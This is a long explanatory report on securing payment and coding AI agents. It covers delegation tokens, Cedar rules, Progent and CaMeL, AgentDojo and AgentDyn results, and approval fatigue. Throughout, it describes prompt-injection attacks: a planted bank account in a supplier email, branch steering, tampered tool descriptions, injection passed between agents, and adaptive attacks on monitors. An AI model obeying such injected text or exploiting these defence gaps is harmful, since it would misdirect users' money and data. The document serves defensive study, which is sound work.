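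AuthZEN, another OpenID Foundation standard, defines the messages between an enforcement point and a decision point. The payment gateway sends a request in a fixed format to check whether a subject may perform an action on a resource in a given context. Dana's company could then replace its decision software without rewriting every gateway. The basic response is yes or no. To use Tallam's other outcomes, such as narrowing or deferring, both systems would need a shared way to express them in the response's optional extra information.

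Booth and colleagues also consider two standards for managing agents over time. SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, can create, update and remove an agent's accounts across many systems, which matters when the company retires the agent. Next Generation Access Control represents users, objects and rules in a single graph. It supports delegation, as well as rules that change after an event.

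### One payment and its token

Suppose Dana asks the agent at 10:00 to pay invoice 7431, which is for 480 euros. The company's authorisation server could issue a token with these fields:

| Field | Content | What the payment server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | Whether the signature comes from a server it trusts |
| Subject | Dana | Whose authority the request uses |
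| Actor | The purchasing agent | Which program is using that authority |
| Audience | The payment server | Whether the token is meant for this service |
| Action | Pay invoice 7431 | Whether the request concerns this invoice |
| Amount | At most 480 euros | Whether the payment is within the limit |
| Payee | The supplier's account on file | Whether the destination matches |
| Expiry | 10:05 | Whether the token is still valid |
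| Key fingerprint | The purchasing agent's public key | Whether the sender holds the matching private key |

The action, amount and payee use Rich Authorization Requests, and the fingerprint comes from DPoP. The actor field comes from token exchange, an OAuth extension.

The agent sends its payment request with the token and a fresh proof that it holds the private key. If the request contains the account from the supplier's email, it fails because the payee doesn't match. A request at 10:06 also fails. When the payment goes through, the log can record that the purchasing agent paid invoice 7431 on Dana's behalf, which neither a shared password nor an API key could establish.

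The expiry time doesn't prevent the agent from paying the same invoice twice before 10:05. To prevent that, the payment server has to track which invoices it has paid or accept each token only once.

A more serious weakness is that the payee details in the token may come from an untrustworthy source. Suppose the agent reads the supplier's email and then requests a token that names the new account. If the authorisation server signs whatever the agent requests, the payment server will find a valid signature, the right agent, a permitted amount and a matching account, and the money will go to the stranger. The authorisation server therefore needs to take the account from the company's supplier records, or ask Dana about any other account. The standards define where such details go but leave the company to decide which source to trust.

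### What a second agent can lose

Suppose another team runs a payments agent that makes transfers for the whole company. The purchasing agent can pass the job to it in several ways, and each gives the payment server different information.

| How the job is passed on | Who appears to be acting | What the payment server can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent shares its token and private key | The purchasing agent, for Dana | That the payments agent sent the request |
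| The payments agent uses its own login | The payments agent | Dana, the purchasing agent and the limit of 480 euros |
| The payments agent exchanges the token for a new one | The payments agent, for Dana, with the purchasing agent listed as an earlier actor | The supplier's email and the reason for the payment |

Sharing the token and key between two agents repeats the mistake of sharing a password. Separate logins avoid that, but they break the link to Dana. The OpenID Foundation describes a chain that runs from a person through a personal agent and a specialised agent to an outside service's agent. The last system in the chain may see only that "Agent D" is making a request. If the payments agent's login allows 5,000 euros, the payment server has no basis for limiting the payment to 480.

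Token exchange preserves the most information about the delegation. The payments agent presents the first token to the authorisation server, which issues a second one. Dana remains the subject, the payments agent becomes the actor, and the purchasing agent appears inside the actor field as the previous actor. The invoice, payee and limit stay the same, and the server should set the expiry no later than 10:05. The second token contains the fingerprint of the payments agent's key, so the purchasing agent can't use it.

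Even so, the exchange standard doesn't require the second token to grant less than the first. The token can name every actor in the chain, but under the standard, services must treat earlier actors as information only. When the payment server decides whether to allow the request, it considers Dana and the payments agent but not the purchasing agent, whose limit may be the lowest of the three. The authorisation server therefore has to apply Tallam's rule, under which every member of the chain must hold the permission, when it issues the new token. This supports the OpenID Foundation's complaint that existing token formats don't cleanly represent a request with several delegations behind it.

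The foundation also warns that permissions can accumulate. If one agent can read email, another can make payments and a third can impersonate both, the third has more power than anyone intended. The foundation proposes reducing permissions at each step and recording where they came from. However, in current systems the purchasing agent cannot judge whether the payments agent is secure enough to receive the job.

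Even a correct token exchange doesn't record the supplier's email, because a token records the agent's authority, not what the agent has read. The concept paper's proposal to track data flows would help, because a decision point could then treat a payment differently if text from outside the company came before it. The agent could also state a purpose in the request, such as "settle invoice 7431", but an agent that has accepted the injected instruction might state the same purpose.

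### Is a valid token enough?

NIST maintains that today's identity standards are the foundation for future agent protocols. Its mostly practical argument is that companies can already issue short-lived tokens that work for one service and grant few permissions, and that many failures come from not doing so. NIST accepts that the standards will have to evolve, and that even an agent with strict limits might exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access.

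Responses to the separate inquiry into agent security were broadly similar. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement that fundamental security practices remain relevant to agents but need adaptation. The dispute is over how much adaptation they need and whether it amounts to building something new.

Some critics argue that permission granted at the start may no longer fit what the agent is doing later. A reader commenting on NIST's August post notes that an agent can switch tools, turn to another data source or delegate to another agent. The company can then lose track of whether the work matches the original intent, even if every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. Another reader writes that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". David Forbes of Block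 Vector Technologies, also commenting there, proposes checking each consequential action against recognised authority just before it happens, and stopping it if the authority can't be established. 1Password, which sells password management software, also wants authorisation to adapt in real time as an agent's behaviour changes.

Suppose Dana's supplier cancels the order at 10:02, after the authorisation server has issued the token. The token remains valid until 10:05, so a payment at 10:03 would match every field in it, although Dana no longer owes the money. The critics are right that the token can't show the cancellation, but NIST's approach doesn't require the payment server to rely on the token alone. A gateway can use AuthZEN to check every payment with a decision point, which can look up the order and refuse. Forbes's check just before the action would fit in the same place.

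The objection is harder to answer when the purpose can't be written as a rule. "Pay only for goods we ordered" is easy to check against an order system. But in Tallam's example, a user who asks an agent to clean up next week's calendar has given it permission to cancel meetings, and no field in a token can specify which cancellations the user would regret. None of the standards on NIST's list solves this problem. Asking the user about each cancellation would, but NIST warns that too many requests lead to careless approval. It points instead to work on "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves beforehand. These would suit predictable jobs such as paying invoices better than tasks in which the agent works out each step as it goes.

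Other critics focus on trust between organisations. The OpenID Foundation believes many of the risks come from how companies decide whom to trust, rather than from token formats or encryption. It points to lists of approved partners kept by hand, unsigned descriptions of services, and weak ways to withdraw access.

The supplier might have a sales agent that tells the purchasing agent about the new bank account and presents a token signed by the supplier's identity server. To verify the signature, Dana's company has to know which key belongs to the supplier. It also has to decide whether that server is authorized to issue tokens for the sales agent. An employee can settle both questions by phone and store the key when there is only one supplier, but with hundreds of suppliers that replace their keys from time to time, the stored list of keys soon contains errors.

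The foundation recommends OpenID Federation, a standard in which an organisation that both companies trust, called a trust anchor, signs statements about its members, directly or through intermediaries. The purchasing agent's software can follow the signatures from the supplier's server up to the anchor and obtain the current key in the process. If any signature fails, the software should refuse the token and not fall back on an old key. The foundation has an interest in recommending its own standard, though it presents the standard as an addition to OAuth and acknowledges that OpenID Federation doesn't stop prompt injection or replace decision and enforcement points.

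Some critics want a more fundamental change. In a comment on NIST's August post, a contributor from the company Hushmesh argues that trusting an agent also means trusting the organisation behind it, including its staff, servers and key management. These dependencies add up when agents from several organisations work together. The commenter wants new cryptographic identifiers that make each dependency verifiable, and Hushmesh is working on such a system. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) also calls for a new approach, built on decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on one central registry, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about their holder. An earlier white paper from the OpenID Foundation's own group, South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), took a middle position, setting out the resources already available for securing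 agents and treating delegated authority and identities designed for agents as long-term questions.

NIST's demonstration is unlikely to settle this part of the dispute, because its first round focuses on agents inside a company. Government agencies also need a way to identify AI agents. In August 2026, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system for doing so across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

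Better trust between organisations would also have a limited effect on the bank-change request. A complete chain of signatures could prove that the message came from the supplier's sales agent. But if someone had injected an instruction into that agent, the message would still contain the wrong account, and Dana would still need to phone the supplier.

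## Limits on individual tool calls in Progent, CaMeL and Cedar

A token can prove that Dana's agent may pay invoice 7431, but some component still has to check that the agent's request names the right account. Three designs make such checks in ordinary software, outside the model. Progent, a research system from Berkeley and two other universities, checks every tool call against a list of rules that can change during a task. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, tracks where each piece of data came from and keeps outsiders' text away from the model that plans the work. Cedar is a language for writing access rules. Amazon released it as open source and now uses it in a gateway for agents.

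Progent, CaMeL and Cedar can each block the payment to the stranger's account. They differ in how much legitimate work they also block and how much they depend on someone writing good rules.

### One payment rule, written in Cedar

A Cedar rule has an effect, a scope and conditions, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. The effect is either to permit or to forbid. The scope names who may do what to which resource, and the conditions test further facts. Suppose Dana's company wants the agent to pay only known suppliers, only to the account on file, and only up to 500 euros:

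```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"purchasing",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource is Supplier
)
when {
    resource.approved &&
    context.account == resource.accountOnFile &&
    context.amount <= 500
};
```

The resource is the supplier, and the context holds the details of the request. The double ampersands mean all three conditions must hold. The amount and the account come from the agent's request, but the approval and the account on file must come from the company's supplier records, as with the payee in the token.

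| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 480 euros to the account on file | Allowed | All three conditions hold |
| 480 euros to the account in the supplier's email | Refused | The accounts differ |
| 300 euros to a company with no supplier record | Refused | The company isn't an approved supplier |
| 1,200 euros to the account on file | Refused | The amount is too high |
| 499 euros to the account on file, for goods nobody ordered | Allowed | The rule doesn't look at orders |
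| Four payments of 500 euros for one invoice of 2,000 | Allowed | The rule looks at one payment at a time |
| 480 euros to a stranger's account that a clerk has entered in the records | Allowed | The rule trusts the records |

The money for the false 499-euro invoice goes to the supplier's usual account, so a stranger gains nothing from it, but a dishonest supplier does and can send another one next week. A fourth condition, that the invoice match an unpaid order with a confirmed delivery, would stop this. It would also stop the agent from paying the electricity bill, which has no order, so the company would need a second rule for such bills or leave them to Dana.

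Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and any request that a rule forbids, even if another rule permits it. When Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for instance because the request lacks a field that the rule mentions, it ignores that rule and decides based on the others. If the company had permitted all payments and written a separate rule to forbid those above 500 euros, a request without a readable amount would cause an error in the second rule, and Cedar would allow the payment under the first. In the version above, the same error leaves no rule that permits the payment, so Cedar refuses it. Cedar's validator can catch many such mistakes beforehand by comparing the rules with a schema, a list of the types and fields that requests may contain.

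AWS built Cedar into AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), AgentCore's gateway intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request before a tool receives it. Security staff can change the rules without editing the agent's code. The gateway is an enforcement point only for the tools that the agent reaches through it.

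In June 2026, AWS extended the gateway with automatic checks on the content of requests and results. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes these checks as helping to detect prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. In August, AWS also extended Cedar rules to agents' memory, so that a company can keep one user's stored data separate from another's (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control*, 2026).

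Cedar returns only yes or no. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a broader layer on top of it and lists what that layer has to add, including approval workflows, evidence for auditors and checks across several agents. If the company wants a changed account to go to Dana rather than fail, the gateway or other software has to send it to her.

### Progent and rules that change during a task

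The Cedar rule stays the same whatever Dana asks for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed rules suit agents badly, because a tool that one task needs may be dangerous in the next. An agent that Dana has asked to email a supplier must be able to send email. If Dana has asked only for a summary of the inbox, an injected instruction could make the agent use the same tool to send the inbox to a stranger.

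A Progent rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback for calls the rule blocks. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. They can use only the call's arguments, so a rule for Dana's agent has to contain the account number itself instead of looking up the account on file as the Cedar rule does.

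For each call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls and then those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions hold determines whether the call is allowed. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. When a call is blocked, a fallback can end the agent's run, ask the user, or return a message explaining the refusal, with an instruction to try something else. Shi and colleagues use the message by default, so an agent that fails to pay one invoice can continue with the others.

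A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The rules can change during the task. The model first looks at the latest tool call, but not its result, and decides whether the call might justify new rules. If so, it reads the result and proposes them. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the proposal with the current rules.

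If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that the current rules P allow, and A(P′) the set that the proposed rules P′ allow, the solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A change is a narrowing if the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow, and it then takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Lowering Dana's limit from 500 to 480 euros for the same account is a narrowing. Replacing "up to 500 euros to the account on file" with "up to 300 euros to any account" is an expansion despite the lower limit, because it allows a 200-euro payment to a stranger. If an injected instruction causes the model to add the stranger's account, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and Dana can refuse it.

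The guarantee stops the agent's permissions from growing without approval, but they can still narrow in a harmful way. Suppose the first rules allow payments of up to 500 euros to any account, because Dana's request didn't mention one. The agent reads the supplier's email, and the model proposes restricting payments to the account given there. This passes the solver's test for a narrowing, so it takes effect without human review, and the agent can then pay only the stranger. The guarantee helps only if the first rules fix the account, or at least the list of accounts.

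A company can set such limits in Progent by writing generic rules, which apply to every task and take priority over the model's rules. If a generic rule forbids payments above 500 euros, no rule that the model writes later can permit one.

### CaMeL and the separation of plan from data

Progent lets the agent read the supplier's email and then checks what the agent tries to do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which keeps the email away from the model that decides on the actions.

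The idea extends a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside material. The quarantined model reads that material and has no tools. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that isolation alone leaves a gap. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in meeting notes, the quarantined model has to read the notes to find it. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the model return a different address, so that the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan is correct.

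CaMeL closes the gap with data labels and an interpreter, a program that runs the plan line by line. When Dana asks for a supplier's open invoice to be paid, the work could proceed as follows.

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the supplier's latest invoice email, extract the amount and the account, and pay.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
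3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number, in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels both values. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

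An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The changed account number does reach step 5, where its label shows that it came from the supplier's email, and a policy that accepts only accounts from the company's records denies the payment. The privileged model could also have written a better program that takes the account number from those records instead of the email.

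CaMeL's second kind of label names who may read a piece of data. Text that the program builds from one supplier's prices inherits their label, so a policy can stop the agent from emailing the prices or that text to anyone the label doesn't name, such as a competitor. Neither the Cedar rule nor a list of allowed tools can do this.

Labels don't determine which outside data the agent should accept. One example policy from Nikolaou and colleagues forbids any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. This would be far too strict for Dana, because the amount on an invoice always comes from the supplier. A looser policy that accepts amounts from suppliers' emails lets through the false invoice for 499 euros. To tell false invoices from genuine ones, the company again needs the order system.

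Outside data can also influence which of several planned steps the program takes. If the privileged model writes "pay at once if the invoice is overdue, otherwise wait for Dana", whoever writes the invoice can trigger immediate payment by making it look overdue. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this branch steering and reports that extra defences reduce it but do not eliminate it.

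### AgentDojo and the first results

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, the benchmark Tallam proposed using for the five-plane design. In it, agents do ordinary jobs while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated settings: an office with email, calendar and files, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Within each setting, every user task is paired with every attacker goal. The bank has 16 of the 97 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which make 144 of the 629 security cases. In one of these cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

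The benchmark measures how often the agent completes its tasks without an attack, how often it completes them correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code calculates these rates from the final state of the simulated accounts and mailboxes, since a language model judge might be misled by the same injected instruction as the agent.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. Attacks succeeded in 39.9 per cent of cases without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it, while task completion stayed about the same. They excluded two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, since Progent can't detect an attack that needs only the permissions the task requires. Progent also reduced attack success in models that already resisted injections well, from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the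 agent and from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained against injections.

In the main test, the software approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval therefore didn't contribute to the 1.0 per cent figure. The result shows that GPT-4o mostly wrote sensible rules even after reading the attackers' text. When the first set of rules was frozen for the whole task, the figure was 2.5 per cent.

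With CaMeL, the agent completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84 per cent without the defence, according to the 2025 paper. Cedar has no comparable score and couldn't have one, because the result would depend on which set of Cedar rules was tested.

### How much work the defences prevent

Several teams reran these systems in 2026, and CaMeL completed far fewer tasks than in the original paper. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested it with Qwen3-max. No attack succeeded, but task completion fell from 66.3 to 43.1 per cent. On a subset of 200 cases, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent (82 seconds instead of 6) because it calls language models repeatedly to write and run its programs. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL again blocked every attack in 629 cases but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. Progent completed 59 of them but failed to stop at least 20 attacks.

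Both comparisons come from teams presenting their own defence, which came out ahead. CaMeL's results also depend on how testers set it up. The privileged model writes its program before it sees any tool results, so it needs the format of each tool's results in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that they had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results, as the original evaluation had done. A rerun with poorer descriptions would make CaMeL look worse than it is. Even so, a loss of more than 20 points with Qwen3-max is hard to reconcile with the 7-point loss in the first report unless the choice of model matters a great deal.

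CaMeL seems to lower task completion less when the model is stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's original developers, compared five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work in which one agent directs four others. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are presumably better at writing a program that works without seeing the data.

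Tasks that nobody can plan in advance are a harder test for both systems. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 tasks in AgentDojo that require the agent to change its plan after reading something, and adds 60 new tasks that all require it. For example, a purchase may turn out to need a login, which then needs a code sent by email. The new tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it finds.

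| Benchmark | Defence | Model | Attack success, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% and 1.0% | About the same |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | Qwen3-max | 21.2% and 0% | 66.3% and 43.1% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% and 0% | 59.8% and 37.1% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | GPT-4o | 37.8% and 1.7% | 53.3% and 6.7% |
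| AgentDyn | Progent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% and 1.6% | 51.7% and 25.0% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | GPT-4o | 37.8% and 0% | 53.3% and 0% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% and 0% | 51.7% and 0% |

CaMeL's design almost guarantees its zero completion on AgentDyn, because CaMeL fixes the program at the start and every task in the benchmark needs a step that the program couldn't have included. Progent can change its rules, but with GPT-4o it still lost nearly all its usefulness. AgentDyn attributes this to the number of tools, which averages 33 per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. The model often failed to grant the right tools, and its mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost everything the agent still needed.

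These results are a worst case for Dana's company. Paying an invoice is among the most predictable office tasks, and AgentDojo's example of paying a bill from a file takes two steps that can be listed in advance. AgentDyn also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how much a user's answers could have helped. For an agent that plans trips or maintains software, though, the results are a serious warning.

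### Attacks that get through

CaMeL's zero attack success rate on AgentDyn is weak evidence of security, because the agent did no useful work there. Its zero on AgentDojo is stronger evidence, because the agent also did useful work, but the result depends on the kind of attack. With Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues measured attack success rates against CaMeL of 12.3 per cent on a benchmark where the attacker tampers with tool descriptions and 35.2 per cent on one where the attack unfolds over many steps. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover tampered tool descriptions, since the privileged model uses them as trusted input when it writes the program. A company that connects its agent to an unknown provider's payment tool therefore lets that provider influence the program.

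The guarantee for a single agent also does not extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL correctly. The first read a database that contained an injected instruction and passed the text on as data. The second included the text in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as its user's wishes and sent private data to an outside address. The remedy was to add a second channel between agents, so that instructions and outside data travel separately. The interpreter keeps any value that comes from a tool out of the instruction channel.

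They tested the remedy on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases for each of the five models. Average attack success was 12.9 per cent with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the second channel. Results without a defence varied widely by model. Attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of cases against GPT-4.1, 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

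Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that newer models no longer need the protection, because in large-scale tests, attacks adapted to their target have succeeded against every frontier model tried. AgentDojo's standard attacks are from 2024, and developers have had time to train against them. For the newest models, the benchmark can therefore hardly measure how much protection a defence adds, though it still measures the defence's drawbacks.

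Few published studies test attacks adapted to these defences. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds against Progent, including text that urged the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools, and found that attack success rose only marginally. *guardscope* (2026), which surveys and measures such monitors, lists only one published study of adaptive attacks on a monitor. That study also tested Progent on AgentDojo, and the defence held, but the attackers used only one template.

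### Who writes the rules

Progent had its best results when people wrote or reviewed its rules. When Shi and colleagues had a person review the initial rules and every expansion of them, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. On a second benchmark, ASB, rules written by the model reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, and rules written by hand reduced it to zero. Most of the model's failures on ASB involved an attacker's tool with a name and description much like those of a legitimate tool. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could tell such tools apart without knowing beforehand which ones to trust. The hand-written rules did better because the people who wrote them already knew this.

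These people were also unusually careful. In the review, Shi and colleagues assumed a user who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any malicious address. Ordinary rule writers do worse. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that writing Progent's rules by hand is error-prone and that the system's guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he still has not fully figured out Amazon's older system of access rules, and he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about policies. CaMeL's developers list the work of writing and maintaining policies among its limitations.

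Having a language model write the rules saves that work, but the model may grant too little or too much. On AgentDyn, the models granted too little. Li, Cao and Xiao studied grants that allow too much. Their system, ToolFence, ties each permission to a tool, the source of each sensitive value, a stage of the task and a number of uses. They collected requests from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on AgentDojo's banking tasks and added more legitimate and illegitimate ones. They then counted how many of the illegitimate requests each version of a grant let through.

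| What the grant specifies | Illegitimate requests that got through |
|---|---|
| The tool only | 89.3% |
| The tool and the source of each value | 84.5% |
| The same, plus the stage of the task | 45.2% |
| The same, plus the number of uses | 6.0% |

Every legitimate request passed in all four versions. The differences between versions depend on the mix of test requests, because the researchers had added requests at the wrong stage and requests that reused an exhausted grant. The first row still shows that a rule allowing the agent to use the payment tool, with no other conditions, stops very little. Such rules are the easiest kind to write. The Cedar rule above would let Dana's agent pay the same bill twice, which a limit of one use per invoice would prevent.

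The illegitimate requests that got past all four limits came from a single task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. Checking where a value came from can't catch this, because the account came from the user. The equivalent for Dana would be getting a convincing phone call and then asking the agent to pay the new account.

Granting too few permissions can also keep an agent from completing its tasks. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, Li, Cao and Xiao switched off the part of ToolFence that adds permissions during a task. Attack success hardly changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent, below the 40.1 per cent of an agent with no defence. When they instead removed the checks on sensitive values, attack success rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent and the completion rate barely changed. This suggests that a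 company should be strict about accounts and amounts, and more generous about which tools an agent may add during a task.

Progent asks for approval only when a rule change would expand the agent's permissions, which happened in 6 per cent of rule changes on AgentDojo. This is encouraging for people who would otherwise have to confirm every step. But few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan, so approval requests would probably be more frequent on more open-ended work.

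AWS lets staff describe a rule in plain language and converts it into Cedar code. Researchers are building more elaborate translators. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes one in which a model drafts Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, and further checks return the draft for revision until it is good enough.

### What a proof about rules can establish

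Cedar's designers kept the language simple partly so that software could analyze it. According to the design paper, *Cedar* (2024), they modelled the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and proved important properties of its design. A separate tool translates rules into logical formulas so that a solver can compare two sets of rules over every possible request, which testing with examples cannot do.

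Suppose the company reorganises forty payment rules into twelve. The solver searches for a request that the old and new rules would decide differently. If it proves that none exists, the new rules allow exactly the same payments as the old ones. If somebody mistyped a 500-euro limit as 5,000, the two sets would give different results for a payment of 501 euros, and the proof would fail.

The same mistake is harder to find in a new rule. A rule that allows payments of "up to 5,000 euros" is valid Cedar, fits the schema, and has no earlier version to compare it with. The company can state a requirement separately, such as "no payment by this agent exceeds 500 euros", and have the solver check the rules against it, but somebody has to get that requirement right. If a language model produced both the rule and the requirement from the same ambiguous sentence, the rule may satisfy the requirement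 even though both are wrong.

CaMeL's proofs are about the flow of data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agents like CaMeL mathematically, proves noninterference, which means that changes to data labelled as untrusted can't affect any value that the system treats as trusted. In its example, an agent extracts a recipient's address from an email, and the address keeps the label "untrusted" through the rest of the program. The theorem assumes that the initial labels are correct. If a clerk has copied a stranger's account into supplier records that the company labels as trusted, the agent pays the stranger even though the proof still holds.

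Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by proving properties of the whole program before any tool runs, for instance that an approval always precedes a certain action. Here too, a language model can help turn the written requirement into logic, but the proof covers only the logic the model wrote.

None of these methods can detect that the 499-euro invoice is false, because the payment satisfies the rule as written. But once a solver has confirmed that the agent can pay at most 500 euros at a time, and only to accounts in the supplier records, staff at Dana's company who know the business can concentrate on who may change those records and whether each invoice matches a delivery.

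## Human and automatic approval in coding agents

No rule in the payment software can establish whether a supplier has really changed banks, so Dana has to phone to find out. Dana will only do that if the approval request gets proper attention. The best evidence on how people treat such requests comes from coding agents, which write, run and test software. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API, the service that lets other companies' programs use its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on approval in their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex.

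### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

A permission mode determines which actions an agent can take without stopping for approval. Both products offer a range of them.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about most actions | Manual mode | A strict approval policy, under which only known-safe read operations run without a question |
| Allow listed actions | A mode that refuses whatever would otherwise need approval, unless a rule allows it | Rules that let chosen commands run outside the sandbox |
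| Work freely inside a sandbox | A sandbox for shell commands, which users can combine with the modes | "Ask for approval", which stops only at the edge of the sandbox |
| Let an automatic reviewer decide | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Check almost nothing | Bypass mode | Full access |

Claude Code's Manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Users can add rules that always allow certain actions, such as running the project's tests, or always forbid others. According to Anthropic, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes but normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan.

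OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the usual sandbox settings for Codex on a developer's machine: the agent can edit files and run commands in the project's folder, has no network access, and must ask for approval to go beyond these limits. Claude Code's sandbox also restricts both files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the sandbox needs both restrictions because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox.

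An automatic reviewer is a separate model call that approves or refuses actions in the user's place. In Codex, it handles only requests that would otherwise go to the user, and the sandbox stays the same. Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's rules first, then allows most file reads and edits within the project and sends most other actions to the reviewer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

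The reviewer in auto mode also considers limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". These limits can disappear when the software compresses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must always apply.

The two companies chose different defaults. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code use it for interactive sessions on every plan. OpenAI recommends starting most tasks with "Ask for approval", and desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

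### Evidence of approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they approve them without reading. NIST compares it to people accepting a malicious login after a flood of phone notifications.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. These figures alone don't prove fatigue, since most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would accept them too. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission prompts. However, a user may reject a plan just because another approach would produce tidier code.

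Many users also turn off the approval questions. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad. Many allowed any command that starts the Python interpreter, and a Python program can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users at OpenAI had written the same kind of rule for Python.

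Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

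The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real codebase. The decline over a session fits approval fatigue, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached the most prompts.

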